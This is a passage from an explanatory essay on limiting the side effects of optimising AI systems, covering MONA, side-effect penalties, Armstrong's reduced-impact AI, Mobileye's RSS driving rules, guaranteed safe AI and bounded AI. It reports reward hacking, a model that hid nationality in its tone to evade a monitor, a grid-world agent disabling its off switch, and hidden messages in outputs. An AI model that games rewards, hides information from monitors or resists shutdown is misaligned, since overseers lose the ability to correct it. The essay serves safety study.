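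MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit into a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately. If a car's step lasts ten seconds, the car can force an oncoming driver to brake within one step, and only the immediate reward and the overseer's judgement can discourage it from doing so.

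MONA also prevents the system from learning good strategies that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Their paper shows that a system trained with MONA can match or beat the expert whose judgement supplies the approval, but it will normally earn less measured reward than a system trained the ordinary way. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, where they thought people could still notice and correct most reward hacking. They proposed it for much more capable systems, whose reward hacking people might not recognise.

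The theorem also doesn't show what a trained system will do. A short-sighted learner can happen upon a long-term strategy if the first step is also rewarded immediately. Richard Ngo objected in 2020 that a system trained on short horizons might still learn to optimise in its own way while it runs. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA removes only the incentive that comes from this stage of training, and that a model may have other aims from elsewhere.

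One experiment in the loan test supports this concern. The researchers reversed the monitor's reward by mistake, so ordinary training rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention it, but hid it in the tone. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality and that this habit shaped what it learned. The concern applies less to a classical driving planner, which scores each plan afresh, than to a language model that has learned habits from billions of pages.

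### Charging for side effects

A system with no incentive to cause harm can still cause it as a by-product. Some researchers therefore subtract a penalty for changing the world, whether or not the change helped the system. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use the form

reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state),

where β sets the strength of the penalty and d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline.

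Their *relative reachability* measure averages, over all possible states s, how much harder s has become to reach:

d = average of max(R(baseline, s) − R(actual, s), 0).

Here R(x, s) is 1 if the system can get from x to s and 0 if it can't, or a value in between if the designers discount for the time it takes. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the system can still return to the baseline, reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so once the system has broken one vase, breaking more adds no penalty. Relative reachability does better, though perhaps not by much. If the state is simply which of 100 vases are intact, breaking one puts half of all states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking all 100 gives a penalty of almost 1, just under twice as much.

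The choice of baseline matters just as much. Krakovna and colleagues tested three in small grid worlds:

- With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took a dish off a sushi conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it, because eating it would be an irreversible change.
- With the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, the agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back to be smashed, as would have happened without it.
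- With the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action, it did neither.

The third baseline, combined with relative reachability, was among the best performers overall, but it needs a safe definition of "doing nothing". Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the car does nothing, it crashes and any coffee inside spills, so an agent driving it incurs no penalty for spilling the coffee. Following the road would be a better default, but designers have to write a different default for each task. Computing reachability between every pair of states is also impractical in anything much larger than a grid world.

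Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change through the system's ability to pursue other goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the system n extra goals, which can be random. In its simplest form, the reward is

R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|,

where Q_i is how well the system could achieve goal i after taking action a, or after doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Spilling paint in a factory would make many goals harder, so the penalty discourages it even if no goal mentions paint. Gains count as well as losses, because a system that escapes being switched off becomes better able to achieve almost anything. Five random goals were enough to prevent side effects in one grid world. In another, an agent that learned by trial and error still disabled its off switch, because the formula looks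 only one step ahead and the switch-off came later.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of states where patterns of cells grow and die by themselves. Agents earned points for creating or removing certain cells, while the researchers kept a count, hidden from the agents, of damage to green cells. They used only one extra goal, produced by a neural network that had learned to compress the agent's view into a single number. The table compares this agent with one trained without a penalty.

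| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Slightly higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells keep appearing | 39% | 111% |

These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about green cells, although the researchers tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on. As the penalty grew stronger, the agent became more cautious and eventually stopped moving. The penalty also affects only what the agent learns, so the agent can still do serious damage during training.

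Neither measure fits the restricted car well. Both count what the system itself could still reach or achieve, and a car that blocks a road loses few of its own options. The formula includes the options lost by the drivers behind it only if somebody adds goals that depend on where those drivers can go. A traffic jam is also reversible, and both methods penalise easily reversible changes lightly or not at all, so they would be better at discouraging a crash than a traffic jam that makes 20 people late.

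### Closing every channel but one

Listing an AI's permitted outputs seems to ensure that it affects the world only through them, and Stuart Armstrong's proposal in *Reduced impact AI* comes closest to enforcing this. He imagines a very capable AI that has to aim a laser at a comet heading for Earth. It should supply the coordinates, have no other effect on the world, and switch itself off.

Armstrong measures its impact by asking whether an even more capable AI could tell, from a slightly blurred record of every particle 50 years later, that the first one had ever run. Let S be that record, X the small physical event that switches the AI on, and B the background facts. The ratio

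P(S | X, B) / P(S | not X, B)

is close to 1 if the future contains no trace of the AI. Penalising a high ratio is, in his words, "a very complicated way of doing nothing", since saving the Earth would leave an obvious trace. He therefore adds the official output O to both sides, and the AI maximises

E[U] − λ × E[P(S | X, O, B) / P(S | not X, Õ, B)].

U is how well the AI achieves its goal, λ weights the penalty, and Õ is the same message typed by chance, for example by random movements in a gas. Once somebody knows the coordinates, nothing else about the future should be further evidence of whether the AI ran. The AI can change the world through its message without penalty, but it is penalized for changing it in any other way.

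Unlike a path-specific objective, this doesn't require anyone to list the side channels, but the AI must understand physics well enough to estimate the ratio, and the designers must define X and O precisely enough for the AI to identify them correctly. A commenter suggested that the AI could do as it liked for 49 years and spend the last year removing the evidence. Armstrong replied that it would have to recreate all the art and engineering that people would otherwise have produced, give them false memories, and catch up with light that had already left the solar system. He proposed making the record sharper further from Earth to make hiding the evidence even harder. He also warned that the message itself could be dangerous and would need separate precautions.

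The warning about the message applies to the restricted car, whose official outputs are its steering and braking. When it parks across a road, all the effects, including the blocked traffic, come through those outputs, so the ratio stays near 1 and the penalty doesn't increase. The penalty would only discourage the car from influencing traffic by an unlisted route, such as radio interference from its electronics. Armstrong's design therefore suits an AI that outputs a few coordinates for a laser better than one that moves a vehicle among other people.

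## Bounding effects with safety rules and limited domains

Path-specific scores and side-effect penalties change what a system gains from its actions. Engineers can instead leave the score alone and limit the results with hard constraints. The best-developed example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which supplies self-driving technology to carmakers, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

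They wanted a proof because road tests can't supply enough evidence. Human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours, and the three thought society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing that would take at least a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour, and the testing would have to start over if one line of the planning software changed. Simulation can miss dangers that an update introduces. If the new version very occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident, a simulator that predicted the old version's accident rate almost perfectly may not include that confusion, so the new version will pass too.

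### Deriving the safe distance

RSS turns five common-sense rules into formulas. A car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or take right of way it hasn't been given. It must also be careful where it can't see far, and avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, imagine that the front car, at speed v_f, suddenly brakes at its maximum rate b_f. The rear car, at speed v_r, takes a response time ρ to react, and in the meantime it may be accelerating at up to a. It then brakes at b_r or harder until it stops. In the worst case, the cars travel these distances:

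- front car, braking: v_f² / (2b_f)
- rear car, before it reacts: v_r ρ + ½aρ²
- rear car, braking: (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r)

Because the front car brakes harder, once the two speeds are equal the rear car is the faster one until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the cars don't touch if the starting gap is more than

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f),

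or more than zero if d is negative. Braun (2018), in *Minimum safe distance*, gives fuller steps and corrects a small error in the original derivation.

Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, the rear car accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres,

which is about two seconds' driving. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

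| Change to the assumptions | Required gap (m) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 40.4 |
| Front car brakes at up to 6 m/s² | 32.0 |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 45.4 |
| Front car could stop instantly | 65.4 |
| Response time of 1.5 s | 73.4 |
| Rear car can brake at only 2 m/s² | 95.5 |

### What the proof covers

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap falls below d. The rear car may then accelerate at no more than a during its response time, and must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof is by induction. The car starts with a safe gap, and whenever the gap becomes too small, the required braking either restores it or stops the car before it hits anything. The next stretch of driving therefore also begins safely.

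Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to sideways distances, oncoming traffic, junctions and pedestrians. On a road where all lanes run side by side, a car can work out its limits for each neighbour separately and obey the strictest. If every car on such a road follows the rules, no two collide. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to formalise the rule for cars following one another and prove that it prevents collisions, then carries the proof over to Python code.

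The RSS proof shows only that a car will not cause an accident, and only while its assumptions hold. On a busy motorway, a car with others on every side still can't stop one of them from swerving into it. And if the rear car assumes the front car can brake at no more than 8 m/s², but the front car can brake at 10, the rear car may hit it at about 6 m/s.

Choosing extreme values for safety also has a drawback. A car that assumes the car in front could stop instantly has to treat all traffic as stationary, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the values. *VLM-CASE* (2026) instead adjusts them to the conditions, basing the car's assumed braking on the reported state of the road surface and adding distance when visibility is poor. The guarantee then also depends on whether those reports are right.

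### Side channels that the rules stop, and those they allow

RSS stops some side-channel strategies. In the earlier overtaking example, a car passes a lorry by relying on an oncoming driver to brake. The two cars start 360 metres apart, each travelling at 25 m/s. For cars approaching head-on, RSS requires a gap at least as long as the combined distance both need to react and stop. With the same response time and acceleration as before, and braking of 4 m/s² for the overtaking car and 3 m/s² for the oncoming car, the cars are 134 metres apart after five seconds, but the rule requires 137. The overtaking car must then brake with three seconds of overtaking left. A planner that must obey the rule can't complete this manoeuvre, even if it predicts the other driver's reaction perfectly.

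Under RSS, a car can still park across the road if nobody is alongside when it turns. The drivers behind keep their distance and stop too, so nobody breaks a rule or gets hurt. The distance rules also allow a car to straddle two lanes near roadworks or cruise at 2 km/h to avoid a parking charge. RSS limits these strategies only where they would bring cars dangerously close together.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered a stricter reading of "careful", in which a car's actions should not affect other road users at all. They rejected it because the car could then change lanes only into gaps so large that nobody else had to adjust, and would end up blocking traffic itself. They want to avoid blocked traffic, but they treat this as a matter of usefulness and leave it out of the safety proof. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), which applies the following-distance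 rule to air traffic, likewise notes that the rule's effect on traffic flow "is not guaranteed".

### Use in cars and standards

According to Mobileye's annual report for 2025, RSS constrains the driving decisions of SuperVision, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to keep watching the road. The company had delivered over 350,000 of these systems by the end of 2025. It also plans to use RSS in Drive, its system for driverless fleets. Popa (2026), in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*, reports that the company will run its own robotaxi service in one US city.

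The engineering association IEEE published a related standard, IEEE 2846, in 2022. It sets out the minimum assumptions a safety model must make about other road users, such as how hard they can brake and how quickly they respond. The working group reviewed RSS along with other models, according to IEEE (2021). IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) announces an amendment that covers more scenarios and more kinds of road user. It lists Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Aurora among the group's voting members, though these companies' cars may not use RSS.

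### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, generalise this way of working. They propose that developers should equip an AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee, built from three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
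- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't

In RSS, the world model contains vehicles with limited acceleration and braking, the specification forbids causing a collision, and the induction argument serves as the verifier.

The definition also requires the world model to include all potential future effects relevant to the specification. A side channel can escape the guarantee if the world model omits the route by which an action does harm, or if the specification doesn't cover the harm. The first would happen if drivers could brake harder than the model allows. In the second case, a perfect traffic model would predict the queue behind a parked car, but the plan to park there would still satisfy a specification that only prohibits collisions.

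Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1, a causal model that human experts have fully audited at level 3, and a model with a formal proof that it follows from the laws of physics at level 4. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to interpret, because it would itself amount to a generally intelligent AI. They suggest that the model should instead specify a set of possible human actions, and that the verifier should check the AI system against all of them.

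RSS already bounds an effect when it lets the front car brake at any rate up to b_f. This is a strength against side channels because nobody has to list the reasons a driver might brake. The proof holds for any reason, such as fear, anger or curiosity, as long as the braking stays within the limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world may be too complex to model well enough. First, any strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Second, if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. Third, a model can include its own uncertainty. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved within the model holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

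That formula sets a demanding standard for a car. At ten steps a second, an hour's drive has 36,000 steps. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for the hour is only about 96.5%. For the formula to guarantee no more than one failure in a billion hours, ε would have to be about 3 in 100 trillion. The true risk would be lower than the formula gives, because most modelling errors don't cause crashes, but the proof doesn't establish how much lower.

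The second reply also has a gap, because the verifier needs a model that people can trust. A dangerous system needs an accurate model to carry out its plans, but that model may be a neural network that nobody can audit.

### What "provable" can mean on a real road

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* presents RSS as a near-term example of guaranteed safe AI. It proposes running the car on software formally proven to be free of common faults, measuring how often the sensors fail, and adding a simple, verified program that restricts what the driving network can output. The car could then be safe even if the network by itself was not.

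The title gained its last two words after a comment by Tom Dietterich, who argued that safety in an open world can't be proved, because nobody can guarantee that a system will recognise every kind of novelty. For example, manufacturers keep introducing new forms of personal transport whose riders move in unfamiliar ways. He suggested stating the assumptions openly and measuring progress by how far engineers can reduce them. Another commenter objected that the proof concerns a toy world where pedestrians also follow rules. The author replied that the aim was to build a car that does not cause accidents, not to prevent all accidents.

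The same essay concludes that when people trick self-driving cars into pulling over or creating other nuisances for drivers, these acts "are not safety issues". By that definition, a car blocking a road for its own benefit isn't a safety issue either.

Some commenters worried that an AI could hide messages in outputs that pass every check. One reply, apparently from Dalrymple, was that an output can't carry a hidden message if it is the only one that meets the specification. If many outputs meet it, designers could try to limit the remaining freedom to perhaps two bits a day. A car's two controls send 160 bits a second, or nearly 14 million a day. Safety rules exclude some of those choices, but a car with only two bits of freedom a day could hardly respond to traffic.

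### The case for limited domains

The supporters of limited systems want to limit abilities or effects while keeping most of the benefits.

Mateusz developed the idea of Bounded AI at the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, as an option if neither slowing AI down nor aligning arbitrarily powerful systems looks likely to succeed. A Bounded AI can have large effects, but only inside a chosen domain and within certain constraints. Developers would state how large its effects could be, and how easily people could interrupt them, both inside and outside the domain. The less certain they are about the size of the effects, the more reliably people must be able to stop the system.

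The proposal depends on what Mateusz calls the Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities Conjecture, the idea that some systems are capable enough to deliver the key benefits of superintelligence but not capable enough to escape control. One example is a laboratory assistant that searches for drugs and tests them on cells. It would need to understand chemistry and design experiments, but its developers would keep it from becoming good at persuasion or at copying itself to other computers. A person or a simple automatic system would check each experiment before it ran.

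The main evidence that the zone exists is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It has removed bottlenecks in biological research and won't cause a catastrophe by itself. It shows that one very useful system can be narrow, but not that narrow systems can deliver most of what people want from superintelligence. Mateusz lists whether the zone exists as an open question.

Dovetail has a more theoretical hypothesis, that an optimiser can be extremely powerful along some dimensions of the state space without affecting the others. It compares such an optimiser to electricity in a wire. The energy could do great damage elsewhere, but engineers understand the physics well enough to know that it will stay in the wire. Dovetail hopes that systems theory will provide a similar understanding of optimisation. So far, no theorem or working system supports the hypothesis.

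The comparison fails in a way that is also helpful. Current in a wire produces electromagnetic waves outside it, which engineers can usually ignore because they are weak. Bird and Layzell's circuits scored well by picking up similar signals from nearby computers. Leaks that are negligible in ordinary engineering may therefore matter when a search selects for anything that raises the score.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* suggests that AI could consist of many separate services. In Mateusz's summary, each service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time, whereas an agent pursues open-ended goals indefinitely. The proposal describes a way of organising AI and doesn't prove that the results will be safe.

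A driving planner already fits the description. It computes each short plan in a fraction of a second, but it runs repeatedly in thousands of cars, and a company may choose between versions based on months of results. Mateusz similarly argues that the safety of Bounded AI depends on the capabilities of the whole system, not just those of the model inside it.

### Limiting the number of actions in a row

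Osogami's *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) proposes a limit that doesn't require defining a domain. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Osogami considers this threshold insufficient because agents gain much of their ability from computation used while running. Penalties for side effects, such as those of Krakovna and colleagues, require the system to observe the state of the world, which is impractical outside simple environments. However, developers know which actions an agent can take, and the agent can count the actions it takes.

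In the simplest version, an agent may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions carries very low risk. After T actions, it must either stop or continue under human supervision. Developers would give a regulator the list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence for it. They could count only actions with tangible effects, such as operating a machine, and leave out internal reasoning steps. The rule would slow the growth of AI autonomy, as Osogami intends.

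Limiting the number of actions shrinks the reachable set, while leaving a variable off the list may not. But such a limit works poorly for the car because, at ten updates a second, 600 actions last only a minute, yet the car might need only 100 to park across a road and block it. Counting each whole manoeuvre as one action would allow longer trips, but the car could then block the road with a single action.

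The evidence is also hard to collect. A car with two controls, each with 256 settings, has 65,536 possible actions at each step and over four billion two-step sequences. Nobody can test them all, and a random sample could easily miss the few sequences that an optimiser would find.

Osogami's argument also assumes that each sequence starts from a state that would normally occur without the agent. This can fail if a car pushes into gaps every morning, within its limit, and local drivers gradually learn to give way. Although the count resets each day, later sequences start with drivers who have already changed their habits. Groups of agents raise a similar problem. Osogami would count the actions of cooperating agents together, but has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

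### Useful work may need dangerous knowledge

Mateusz calls a domain high-risk if the abilities that produce great benefits in it are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage. Examples include self-driving cars, medical research and psychotherapy. A car must predict when a cyclist will swerve in order to drive safely, and the same knowledge could help it frighten cyclists into keeping back.

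One reply is that the overlap is only partial. A model for drug research doesn't need to know much about politics or society, and developers can restrict its training data. In riskier fields, they can limit AI to subtasks that people can check. Mateusz also pointed out that language models' abilities were uneven in early 2025, when OpenAI's o1 could answer PhD-level questions but not play tic-tac-toe perfectly. General models have since improved so much that such examples are weak evidence of a lasting limit. A commenter on the proposal doubted that anyone yet knows how to build a system that reasons very well in one domain without becoming good at reasoning in general.

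For driving, it is better to leave the knowledge in place and restrict its use. A verified program that checks distances and speeds works the same whether or not the network understands fear. One commenter on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* expected such a program either to restrict the car so much that it couldn't drive well or to allow actions that nobody could prove safe. The author replied that the right-of-way rules are simple and that, in ordinary driving, the program mostly has to limit speed. Mobileye's sales suggest that cars can drive usefully under RSS, although a person supervises every SuperVision car. They are little evidence of whether a program could check for intimidation or obstruction, because nobody has a formula for those like the one for following distance.

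### Competition may lift the limits

Companies also have commercial reasons to remove limits, as critics of tool AI pointed out. Mateusz accepts that the biggest AI companies aren't interested in systems that are safe because they are bounded. The hope is that a profitable alternative would change what companies aim for, and that governments would require limits in high-risk applications. A commenter answered that convincing the leading companies wouldn't be enough, because many others would soon be able to build powerful AI and one of them would. Mateusz replied that people's views of the risks and benefits depend partly on which kinds of AI are in use, and that it might be possible, though not easy, to influence this.

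A company can also weaken a limit without removing it. If it assumes that the car in front can brake at no more than 6 m/s² instead of 8, the required gap at 20 m/s falls from 40.4 to 32.0 metres. A lane then fits over a fifth more five-metre cars, and other drivers have less room to cut in. The software still satisfies its proof, but if the car in front does brake at 8 m/s², the one behind may hit it at about 8 m/s. If regulators set these values, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose, no company can gain an advantage by choosing optimistic ones, at least within one country.

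Competition can also give companies a reason to adopt a limit. Mobileye presents RSS as a commercial advantage, partly because it expects the model to help with regulatory approval. Carmakers also want to prevent crashes, which injure customers and lead to lawsuits. They have little financial reason to avoid delaying strangers, so a limit on that kind of side channel will probably depend on regulation.
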